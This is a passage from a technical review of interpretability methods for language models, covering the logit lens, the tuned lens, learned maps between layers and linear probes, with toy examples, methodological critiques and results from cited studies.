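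Current models often commit to a token late. Hu applied the raw lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters while they generated text. The share of tokens committed in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was over half in five of the six models. The spread may partly reflect the text the models generated. Hu gave them plain prompts without a chat format and always took the most probable token. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in a loop and used only 45 different tokens.

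An untrained network is a useful control for patterns like these. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that in GPT2-XL, the token in second place tends to settle after the one in first place, the third after the second, and so on. They suggest that the model performs a series of tasks, one for each place in the ranking. But they found much the same order, down to fourth place, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, where training can't be responsible. A simpler possible explanation is that scores lower in the ranking are closer together, so small changes reorder them more easily.

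Commitment layers also help interpret the agreement curve. If predictions never change after first matching the final answer, agreement at layer $\ell$ equals the share of prompts that have committed by that layer. In general, agreement is higher, and the difference is the share of prompts whose prediction matches the final one at layer $\ell$ but changes later.

### Jumps and slopes that come from the measure

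The shape of an accuracy curve doesn't reliably show how any one prediction develops. Suppose the correct token competes with a single rival on each of ten prompts. In the first case, the correct token's logit is 1.8 below the rival's at layer 11 and gains 0.4 per layer on every prompt. Accuracy then jumps from 0% to 100% at layer 16, even though each prediction changes gradually. In the second case, the correct token goes from 1.8 behind to 1.8 ahead in a single layer, but at a different layer for each prompt, from 11 to 20. Accuracy then rises by 10 percentage points per layer, even though each prediction changes abruptly.

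| Layer | Accuracy, all climb gradually | Mean probability, all climb gradually | Accuracy, each jumps at its own layer | Mean probability, each jumps at its own layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 0.14 | 10% | 0.21 |
| 13 | 0% | 0.27 | 30% | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 100% | 0.55 | 60% | 0.57 |
| 18 | 100% | 0.73 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.86 | 100% | 0.86 |

The accuracy curves misrepresent how individual prompts change. Accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% between layers 15 and 16 when every prompt changes gradually, but rises by a steady ten points per layer when every prompt changes abruptly. Plotting mean probability instead removes the false jump, but makes the two cases look almost the same.

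The false jump comes from a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect in claims that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. If a test counts a success whenever a score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the reported success rate is $P(Z > \tau)$, which can change sharply even when the distribution of $Z$ shifts smoothly. For readouts, $Z$ is the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, and $\tau$ is zero.

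The false slope comes from averaging events that happen at different times. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) documents a close parallel during training. Average loss falls smoothly, but the loss on an individual token tends to drop within a fairly short stretch, and different tokens drop at very different stages. The evidence is from training steps rather than layers, but the arithmetic is the same.

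A sharp jump in the median rank does not show that all cases switch at the same layer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, the median rank of the target emotion word across 90 cases stays around 10,000 until layer 22 and reaches the top two at layer 23. Even if each case jumped from 10,000th to 1st place at a different layer, the median would still jump once half of them had switched.

The remedy is to keep the logit difference for every prompt at every layer and look at some of the individual curves. Another option is to align the prompts at their own commitment layers before averaging. In the invented example, the average logit difference then rises by 0.4 at the commitment layer in the gradual version and by 3.6 in the abrupt one. Aligning accuracy in the same way would not distinguish the two versions, because the top token changes at the commitment layer by definition.

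Averaged accuracy sometimes jumps in real data. In Qwen3-4B, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal saw accuracy on the CommonsenseQA dataset go from 0.26, about chance for four options, to 0.87 at layer 25. Averaging can only blur a jump, so the model must switch to the correct answer at nearly the same layer on most of these questions. It's unclear whether the correct letter's lead jumps at that layer or had been growing before it on all the questions at once.

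They call this the Hard Decision Layer and define it as the layer where the average rank of the eventual answer improves most. Every curve has a largest step, so finding one is weak evidence of an abrupt decision. In Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, the average rank at that layer improves only from 2.72 to 1.97 out of 4, and accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.45, short of the final 0.59. The option labels also change the curve's shape. On the same questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 0.70 at layer 25 and 0.72 at the end with the labels A to D, but 0.57 and 0.77 with Roman numerals. Some of the abruptness therefore comes from using letters as labels.

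### Early guesses and later refinement

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, by Gupta and colleagues, gives the fullest account of what these curves look like. It was first posted in 2025 and revised in March 2026, and it covers GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. All its main readouts come from the tuned lens because Gupta and colleagues don't trust the raw lens in early layers.

Gupta and colleagues began with ordinary next-token prediction on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. As the previous section described, the ten most common tokens dominate Pythia-6.9B's first-layer guesses. About 80% of those first-layer guesses have changed by the last layer. When the first layer predicts a token outside the thousand most common, the final prediction is almost always different. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that when a model has almost no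 information about the context, the best strategy is to predict words that are common everywhere.

With the raw lens, by contrast, most of the top tokens in early layers come from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues point out that this group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a readout that was mostly noise would usually pick one of them. Someone using only the raw lens might conclude that models predict rare words in early layers and common ones later.

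So we need to know whether the common words come from the model or from the tuned lens, which is trained to match the final output. Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which the token "the" contributed a thousandth as much as usual to the training signal. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers. They also argue that a bias in the lens should appear at every layer, since each layer's lens has the same objective, but common words dominate only in early layers.

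The experiment is good evidence against a simple training bias, but the argument about layers is weaker. If a state contains little about the context, predicting common words is the best way to match the final output on average. Early layers have such states. So the readouts show that the first layer contains little context, but they don't show whether the model itself makes anything like a guess there or uses that guess later.

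The same issue affects Gupta and colleagues' finding on parts of speech. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that easy predictions need fewer layers. But a readout that defaults to common words will match them early, even when it has not used the sentence at all. Measuring the last time a token crosses a given rank, instead of the first, gave a similar order. This reduces the role of lucky first appearances but doesn't remove the problem completely, because a default guess that happens to be right never needs to change.

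They checked the result with what they call early exiting, counting how often the tuned lens's top token at each layer matched the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for content words. These counts give the agreement curve, split by type of word. The curve shows how often stopping at a given layer would produce the final prediction, but because it uses the same lens, it doesn't independently confirm the result.

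For factual answers, the first token of a multi-token answer appeared in later layers than the tokens after it, as the layer numbers in the previous section show. Early matches were also much more common for the last token of an answer than for the first, which makes sense because "City" is easy to guess once "New York" is in the input. The comparison between short and long answers is less certain. When the model was right, single-token answers appeared earlier than the first token of longer ones, but this difference disappeared for wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5, to identify which wrong continuations were attempts at a fact and where each one ended.

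Gupta and colleagues tested only one case without relying on the lens, that of multiple-choice questions, where the valid options rise to the top before the model chooses among them. They placed the transition at the first layer where the valid options fill the top places, so for MMLU the top four must be A, B, C and D. To test this with activation patching, they ran the model on a sentiment question, took the state at the answer position after some layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

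Some switch of this kind was bound to occur. A patch at the last layer replaces everything the output head receives, so the sentiment answer must come out, while after a patch near the start, most layers can still use the MMLU question. The location of the switch is more informative. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, it was close to the transition predicted with the tuned lens. In Llama3-8B the prediction failed. The word "neutral" stayed near the top although it wasn't an option, and one of the letters sometimes appeared in lower case, so the strict rule put the transition too late. The patching results support the claim that the state comes to specify which kind of answer to give partway through the layers, but they provide much less support for the idea that the remaining layers reason about which option is correct.

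### Wrong answers commit only slightly later

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) used the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets to test whether settling on an answer in a late layer means that the model is uncertain. It counted wrong answers as uncertain and compared only the probabilities of the answer letters.

The probability of the model's eventual choice rose sharply at about the same layers whether that choice was right or wrong, but levelled off at a lower value when it was wrong. Models committed to wrong answers slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and committing late was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset version, but mostly below 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so the commitment layer of a single answer is a very weak predictor of whether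 it is correct.

These results fit with those of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who found that most of their models switched at the same layer on nearly every dataset. Both findings may arise because the layer depends mainly on when the model turns its choice into a letter, which it has to do whether the choice is right or wrong. If so, the switch may happen at a different layer on questions without lettered options.

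The readouts from all layers together contain more information than the commitment layer alone. *LLM Microscope* trained classifiers on four measures from every layer: entropy, the rank and log probability of the generated token, and whether that token was among the most probable ones. Using the raw lens, the classifiers were 73% to 78% accurate at predicting whether an answer to a trivia question was right, across six models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 57% to 74% accurate. The final layer's confidence may account for much of the classifiers' accuracy, since they received all layers together.

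Chen and colleagues used a different measure and found a pattern that seems to point the other way. For long written solutions to mathematics and science problems, they calculated the share of tokens whose readouts did not come close to the final distribution until roughly the last 15% of layers. Solutions with a higher share were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 over 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, although each correlation rests on only five groups of solutions. Kim and colleagues timed one answer letter, while Chen and colleagues counted tokens throughout a solution, so the two results do not contradict each other. In one example from Chen and colleagues, words like "and" and "is" converge early, and the results of calculations converge late. A solution with more calculation would therefore have a higher share, even if no individual token took longer than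 usual.

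## How to correct for layers that use different coordinates

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it stored its predictions in the coordinates that the output head expects. If a layer uses other coordinates, the accuracy curve shows a lag even when the answer is already there. Researchers usually correct for this by learning a translation for each layer from examples and decoding the translated state. This removes part of the lag in most models tried, but the learned translation may supply some of the answer itself, a problem the raw lens doesn't have.

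### A quarter turn in two dimensions

Suppose the unembedding matrix has rows (3, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 3) for "Rome", and a middle layer has the state (0, 2) on a prompt whose answer is Paris. The logits are 0 and 6, so the raw lens gives "Rome" with a probability above 99%. Rotating the state a quarter turn clockwise gives (2, 0), which changes the logits to 6 and 0 and the readout to "Paris". The rotation adds no information, because reversing it recovers the original state exactly.

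If the whole layer is rotated in this way, prompts whose answer is Rome have the state (−2, 0).

| Correct answer | State at the layer | Raw logits (Paris, Rome) | State after the turn | New logits (Paris, Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (0, 2) | 0, 6 | (2, 0) | 6, 0 |
| Rome | (−2, 0) | −6, 0 | (0, 2) | 0, 6 |

The raw lens gives "Rome" both times. On an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt, it would score 50% and make the layer look biased toward Rome, even though the layer separates the cities perfectly.

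A constant shift can cause a similar error. Suppose the later layers add (2, 0) to every state. Decoding the early state (0, 1) gives logits of 0 for "Paris" and 3 for "Rome", so the readout is "Rome". The later layers change that state to (2, 1), which gives logits of 6 and 3, so the final answer is "Paris". Adding (2, 0) to the early state before decoding corrects the readout.

Translating an early layer's hidden states into the final layer's coordinates is only meaningful if we use the same map for every prompt, because a map chosen separately for each prompt could produce any answer. Finding that map takes many pairs of hidden states and final outputs, since a single hidden state isn't enough to determine it.

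### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the standard version of this correction in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It inserts one learned map per layer in front of the unchanged output head:

$$\tilde p^{\,\mathrm{tuned}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The square matrix $A_\ell$ can turn, stretch and mix the dimensions, and the vector $b_\ell$ adds a constant. A map of this form is called affine. The normalisation comes after the map, though some accounts leave it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, omits it from its formula.

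The language model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so as to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the readout:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p^{\,\mathrm{tuned}}_\ell)\big]$$

The training target is the model's entire output distribution, even when its top token differs from the real text. $A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so training begins from the raw lens and adjusts it only where doing so brings the readout closer to the final output.

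Belrose and colleagues trained the maps for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 65 million in total. They used text from each model's pretraining validation set where they could. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so for those they used the Pile, a large open text collection. They evaluated on a separate 16.4 million tokens. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

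In the largest GPT-2, each map has about 2.6 million parameters. A new output head for each layer would have about 80 million, and Belrose and colleagues found that such heads trained more slowly and often gave worse predictions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses their recipe for the maps with the same settings.

### What the correction improves

The main tests measured perplexity on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia models with up to 20 billion parameters. A perplexity of 20 means that the readout was as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the raw lens in all of these tests, and its curves varied less between independently trained models. On BLOOM-560M, it helped whether or not the readout kept the model's last layer, as nostalgebraist had tried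 on GPT-Neo, so the two fixes seem to correct partly different problems.

The tuned lens also greatly reduced the bias towards particular tokens, which was 4 to 5 bits at most layers for the raw lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. This is less impressive than it sounds, because training on KL divergence penalises any token that the lens predicts too often or too rarely on average. A well-trained lens will therefore have low bias even at a layer that contains very little information.

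Moving the maps between layers gives better evidence that they correct a real change of coordinates. In Pythia-12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss in performance. The loss was greater where the two layers' hidden states varied in less similar ways, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss. Both results are expected if the coordinates change gradually with depth. Maps can also keep working after a model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. On chat conversations it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna, and on general text it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse.

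The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about commitment layers. For each question, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia-12B's top answer stops changing with the point in training at which its final answer stopped changing. One would expect questions that take longer to learn to need more layers. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, the tuned lens gave the expected positive correlation (0.585), but the raw lens gave a negative one (−0.340). The tuned lens had the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

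### Linear shortcuts between layers

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, took a cheaper route. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model, recorded the hidden states at one random position in each, and used linear regression to predict the state after a later layer $m$ from the state after layer $\ell$:

$$\min_{A}\ \sum_i \big\|A\,h_\ell^{(i)} - h_m^{(i)}\big\|^2$$

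This regression works between any two layers, and setting $m = L$ gives an estimate of the final state that the output head can decode. It has no constant term. It is also fitted to reproduce the vector, whereas the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the output probabilities, so the fit may depend largely on dimensions that vary a lot but barely affect the prediction.

In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token after this mapping matched the model's final top token 28% to 45% of the time in early layers. Until layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than without the mapping. In BERT, states from the first ten layers almost never gave the final prediction without the mapping.

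An example from the 24-layer BERT shows that the map doesn't simply reproduce the final output. The sentence was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a blank. At layer 12, the unmapped readout began with "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", while the mapped readout listed years from 2006 to 2010. The final predictions were all months, starting with "september". The layer-12 state therefore seems to indicate that a date belongs in the blank, but not which kind of date.

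Yom Din and colleagues also checked by hand whether the predictions were grammatically plausible. Across 50 sentences and all layers, 85.4% of the top five tokens were plausible with the map, compared with 52.8% without it.

Both methods translate each token position separately, so unlike attention, they cannot bring in information from other positions. Any correct prediction from a translated readout must come from the state at that position and what the map learned in training.

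### Splitting the lag in two

Once there is a translated readout, the lag divides into a part that translation recovers and a part that it doesn't. If $T_\ell$ is the accuracy of the translated readout at layer $\ell$, then

$$\underbrace{A_L - A_\ell}_{\text{lag}} = \underbrace{(T_\ell - A_\ell)}_{\text{recovered}} + \underbrace{(A_L - T_\ell)}_{\text{not recovered}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that final accuracy is 80%, and that at layer 12 the raw readout scores 10% and the translated readout scores 45%. The raw readout trails the final output by 70 points, and translation closes half of that gap.

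The recovered part includes everything the map contributes, which could be a change of coordinates or something else. The unrecovered part includes answers that the model hasn't computed yet, as well as any stored at another token position or in a form that no affine map can read. So the subtraction doesn't establish that the recovered part is due to different coordinates, or that the rest is computation still to come.

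The figures also show only the net change, since translation can make some right answers wrong. In this example, the raw readout gets 10 of 100 questions right and the translated one gets 45. If translation loses 4 of the original 10, it must gain 39 others. Such losses are a sign that one map doesn't suit every state at that layer.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, a learned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers four- to sevenfold. The study also decoded what individual units in the perceptron layers add to the hidden state. With the raw lens, 38.7% of the units had a nameable category. When a unit could count under either the raw or the learned lens, the figure was 65.3%, and in one layer it rose from 15% to 73%. The combined figure could not be lower than the raw lens's, because a unit needed to pass under only one of the two. About 35% of the units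 passed under neither. The learned lens made some units harder to read, because they already used the output head's coordinates while most of their layer did not.

The six-layer shift comes from the same study. It was seen on the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". With the learned lens, a component at layer 3 already promotes "worst" and one at layer 5 promotes "opposite". But at layer 3, "worst" is the last of the five tokens listed, behind "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". It ranks first only in the final layers with either lens, so the shift is only in when the word first appears near the top. The result comes from one prompt and one training run of a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter model with unusual components designed to be easy to interpret.

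### The translation may supply the answer

The main objection to learned lenses is that they are trained on what they're supposed to detect. A map trained to turn early states into final predictions could learn to do some of the later layers' computation itself.

Suppose that, after "The capital of France is", an early state encodes France but not yet that the sentence is about its capital. If "Paris" is the model's most common final prediction after states like this one, the lens will learn to output "Paris". On a test of only capital cities, the lens could then score very well at a layer where the state doesn't yet encode that the sentence is about a capital.

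The training objective encourages this. If the map could take any form, the readout with the lowest average KL divergence would be

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p \mid h_\ell = h\,\big]$$

which is the average of the model's final distributions over all contexts that lead to the state $h$. In other words, the lens learns to forecast what the model will eventually output, given this state. The documentation of *Tuned Lens* describes the result in similar terms, as "the best prediction that can be made" from the intermediate state. That isn't the same as a prediction the model has already made. The tendency to forecast may also be why tuned lenses skip intermediate steps more than the raw lens does, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes.

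The quarter turn in the toy example is ambiguous in the same way. The state (0, 2) might be "Paris" in unfamiliar coordinates, or it might be "France", which the map turns towards "Paris", and the arithmetic is the same in both cases. Even a pure rotation, which neither adds nor removes information, can turn each country's direction towards its capital.

### How far the usual reply goes

Belrose and colleagues reply that the lens is trained only on the model's own output, so training does not reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. This is a good answer to the concern that a probe trained on correct answers could pick up facts the model never uses, because a lens trained on the model's output has much less opportunity to do so. But the model's output includes the results of all the later layers, and the objection here is that the lens may learn to predict those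 results from an earlier state.

A second reply is that the map is only affine. It can't carry out a chain of reasoning or look at other positions, so it can't replace the later layers in general. But it can still learn simple associations, such as France to Paris, and with 2.6 million parameters per layer and 65 million training tokens, it could learn many of them.

Because the translation is limited to affine maps, it can miss information in a layer as well as add to it. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and gave it a nonlinear output head. The head reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. An ordinary language model has a linear head, so its answer must be in linear form by the last layer. Its middle layers don't have this constraint and may hold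 information in a form that a translated readout would miss.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They looked for the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output when erased. To erase a direction, they set the state's value along it to its average. They then erased the same directions in the model's own states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

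A second test on Pythia-160M replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text. The lens's output and the model's output tended to shift in similar ways, more so at later layers and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the raw one.

These tests make it unlikely that the lens depends on features that the model ignores. They are much weaker at detecting the problem in the France example. Erasing "France" would disrupt the "Paris" prediction equally in the lens and the model, because the model needs to know the country before it can find the capital. Both tests could therefore be passed even if the lens itself had performed the last step, from country to capital.

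*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave four open models long sequences of symbols from random processes whose true next-symbol probabilities could be calculated exactly. The researchers trained tuned lenses in the usual way, on each model's own output. Readouts from early to middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. Since the lenses had never trained on the true probabilities, the researchers conclude that the model holds a better prediction partway through and that later layers move away from it.

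A lens could predict better than the output it was trained on even if no layer of the model contained the better prediction. The lens learns an average of the model's outputs, and averaging removes errors that vary from one context to another. The states must still contain a good deal of information about the process, or no map from them could do this.

### The training text can change the readout

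In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that the map itself affects the prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the text used to fit the lens. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, they applied two lenses to the same hidden state at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B. The lens fitted on English text gave "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text gave the Chinese word for London.

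The language used to fit a lens also affected its predictions in other tests. With linear maps related to the tuned lens, the English and Chinese versions gave different top tokens on 94% of 80 prompts at layer 24, falling to 24% at layer 29. Most of the study used Jacobian lenses, which replace the later layers with their average first-order effect on the final state. On Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses disagreed on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%, so sampling variation can't explain the difference between languages.

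He and colleagues then broke down the rows of the unembedding matrix into features that tokens can share, such as one for "London" in two languages. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both top tokens on 75%. In many cases, then, the state seems to determine the concept while the lens determines the word. At layer 21, the same feature contributed most to both top tokens on only 26% of prompts, so the top tokens there differed in more than language.

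If only "London" counts as correct, a lens fitted on Chinese text could have zero accuracy at a layer where one fitted on English text scores well. How much of the lag is removed by translating between coordinates therefore depends on the lens and its training text as well as on the model.

### Controls for a learned lens

Restricting the map is a useful control. Fitting only the constant $b_\ell$ shows how much of the recovery comes from a shift that is the same on every prompt. A diagonal map also rescales each dimension, but it can't move information between dimensions. In the toy example, it could turn (0, 2) into (2, 0) only by adding 2 to the first coordinate of every state.

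*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) examines tasks where adding a vector to the hidden states made a model answer correctly, although the logit lens couldn't read the answer at any layer. There were 14 such cases across 12 tasks and six models, and a diagonal correction resolved only one. Nadaf takes this to rule out different coordinates as the explanation. The result does count against simple differences in scale and offset, but a diagonal map can't undo a rotation, so the most obvious kind of mismatch remains untested. Nadaf also fitted the maps by squared error, which may explain why layers that needed larger corrections tended to become harder to read.

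A low-rank map passes its input through a small number of dimensions. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) uses 1% of the model's width, or 16 dimensions for a model with 1,600. At that size, the map has about 51,000 parameters and much less room to store separate associations than a full matrix. If it removes most of the lag, a large memorised table is unlikely to explain the improvement. If it fails, the result is hard to interpret, because undoing a rotation of all 1,600 dimensions would need a full matrix.

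Testing on different text is just as important, and that text has to differ enough from the text used for fitting. When Yom Din and colleagues swapped maps fitted on Wikipedia and on news articles, agreement with the final prediction fell by 5.5% and 8% in GPT-2 and hardly changed in BERT. The maps transferred fairly well between these two sources, but both are edited English prose, and He and colleagues found far larger effects from changing the language. In *What do your logits know?*, the questions are about images, but the lenses were fitted and evaluated on the Pile, which is text, so good scores there don't guarantee good readouts on image prompts.

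Test positions should also come from separate documents. Neighbouring positions often have similar states, so a random split can put near-copies of the training data in the test set. For the linear probes in the belief-state study, the choice of split made little difference on three of the four types of sequence. On the fourth, in the worst example it gives, the fit fell from 0.88 with randomly chosen positions to 0.64 with a separate stretch of the sequence. *Surrogate Fidelity* trains its tuned lenses on one set of yes-or-no questions and tests them on 100 others. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, which avoids treating related positions as independent evidence.

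Training a second lens on shuffled targets shows how much of a score comes from frequencies alone. This control pairs each state with the output from a different context, trains the second lens on those pairs, and scores both lenses on new data. In the belief-state study, lenses trained on shuffled or random probabilities did much worse than lenses trained on the true ones. In one of Nadaf's results, the control changed the conclusion. A small neural network trained to name the colour of an object had the right colour among its top ten guesses for 82% to 88% of objects, depending on the language model. The same network trained on shuffled colours scored 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that guessing the usual ones is enough to score well, so the first result was no evidence that the states contained the answer.

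None of these controls fully deals with the France example, because the association between a country and its capital is real, holds in many kinds of text and disappears when one shuffles the targets. A more direct check is to use questions that share a subject but have different answers. If the translated readout gives "Paris" for both the capital of France and its largest port, the lens is probably relying on the country alone. If it gives "Paris" for the capital and "Marseille" for the port, and is similarly correct for many other countries, the state must already reflect which fact the question is about. Even then, the lens may have combined the country with the question itself. Testing whether the model had already done so requires changing the state and observing what the remaining layers do.

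## How to check whether the answer is present but the output head cannot read it

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, so when the model answers wrongly, that training doesn't favor the right answer. A linear probe trained on correct answers can still find it. If the probe is right at a layer where the logit lens is wrong, the hidden state must contain something related to the answer that the output head doesn't read. This doesn't show that the model has computed the answer, because the probe may have computed part of it.

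### Training a probe at every layer

To train the probes, one runs the model on prompts with known answers and saves the hidden state after each layer, at the position where the model is about to answer. Each layer gets its own probe, and the model itself stays frozen. If the answer is one of a few options, the probe has a row of weights $u_k$ and a constant $c_k$ for each option $k$, and it picks the option with the highest score:

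$$\hat y_\ell = \arg\max_k\,\big(u_k^\top h_\ell + c_k\big)$$

If the answer is a number, one row is enough. The probe predicts $\hat n = u^\top h_\ell + c$, and the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (n_i - \hat n_i)^2}{\sum_i (n_i - \bar n)^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

Probes overfit easily. With 4,096 dimensions and 800 prompts, a linear probe can usually reproduce any set of labels exactly, including random ones. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) therefore treats $R^2$ on the training data as meaningless and tests its probes on counts left out of training. Ridge regression reduces overfitting by penalising large weights, but only testing on new prompts shows whether the probe still overfits.

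*RepProbe* (2026), a study of video models that miscount repeated actions, points out that a linear probe on the final state has no more capacity than the output head. The probe still has an advantage because its rows only have to suit one task, while the head's row for "three" has to work in every kind of text.

For a fair comparison, the probe and the lens must use the same position, test prompts, answer options and label. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Which Way Did It Move?*, gave LLaVA-Video-7B, a video question-answering model, clips of a single object moving left, right, up or down. The question listed the four directions as lettered options in random order. At the final position, linear probes recovered the direction with 95.3% accuracy, but the lens stayed near chance, and the model answered correctly only 27.6% of the time.

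However, the probe had to predict the direction, while the lens had to predict the letter that stood for it in that prompt. Much of the gap may exist because the model never matched the direction to its letter, which is also how Lee and colleagues interpret it. A second probe trained on the correct letter would help test this. The letters can't be the whole problem, because the model also failed when it could answer in its own words. After fine-tuning on 100,000 synthetic videos, the lens matched the direction probe in the final layers and the model answered 99.7% of questions correctly.

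### What a gap means geometrically

Suppose the toy model has a third dimension that the output head does not use. The head's rows are now (3, 0, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 3, 0) for "Rome", and the probe's weights are (0, 0, 1).

| Correct answer | Hidden state | Logits (Paris, Rome) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1, 2) | 3, 3 | 2 |
| Rome | (1, 1, −2) | 3, 3 | −2 |

The probe separates the two answers perfectly, but the lens gives a tie both times. The probe's direction is at right angles to both output rows, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. More generally, if normalisation is left aside, moving a state a distance $a$ along the probe's direction changes the logit of token $k$ by

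$$\Delta z_k = a\,\lVert w_k\rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $w_k$ is the token's output row and $\theta_k$ is the angle between that row and the probe's direction. With a cosine near zero, even a large change in what the probe reads barely affects the logit.

Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a small cosine needs to be compared with the value for random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages about 0.012 in absolute value. The distance $a$ also matters, because a large $a$ can make up for a small cosine.

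The probe's direction can also differ from the direction in which the answer moves the states. Suppose the first number in a state is the answer plus ten times some noise, and the second is the noise alone. The best probe subtracts ten times the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −10), which is 84 degrees from (1, 0), the direction in which the answer moves the state. An output row along (1, 0) would respond to the answer, but the noise would obscure it. So it helps to measure the angle for the difference between average states as well as for the probe.

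### Two models in which the lens catches up

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, studied TabPFN v2, a transformer that predicts the missing values in new rows of an input table. They gave it tables in which the target followed a simple formula, such as $z = a \cdot b + c$, and examined the vector at the position of the missing value. A linear probe predicted the answer very accurately from layer 5. The model's own output head, applied early, gave the right answer only around layer 8. They conclude that the model computes the solution early and goes on processing it before converting it to the output format.

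But probes could also recover $a$, $b$, $c$ and the product $a \cdot b$ from the same position at layer 5. When the target is a weighted sum of two inputs with fixed weights, a probe that can read the inputs can compute the sum itself. Even when the target includes a multiplication, a linear probe can score well if the model has not multiplied the inputs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best linear formula in the inputs reaches an $R^2$ of 0.95 for $a \cdot b + c$. A stricter test centres the inputs on zero and probes for the product alone, which no linear formula can then predict at all. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar ran a separate probe for the product. Its score rose sharply at layer 6 and dropped at the last layer, which is consistent with a model that multiplies in its middle layers.

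*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on the language model Gemma-2-9B. The prompts describe two groups of three numbered items, linked by the same two relations. Each prompt matches one item to its counterpart in the other group, and the model has to match another. The numbering is irregular so that the model can't simply add three, as it could if the groups were numbered 1 to 3 and 4 to 6.

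At the last token, the linear probe's probability for the correct item typically rose at an earlier layer than the lens's. Two curves show this difference, but the number of layers between the rises isn't stated. The probe's probability could also rise earlier partly because the probe chooses only among the answer options, while the lens covers the whole vocabulary.

### A model in which the lens stays behind

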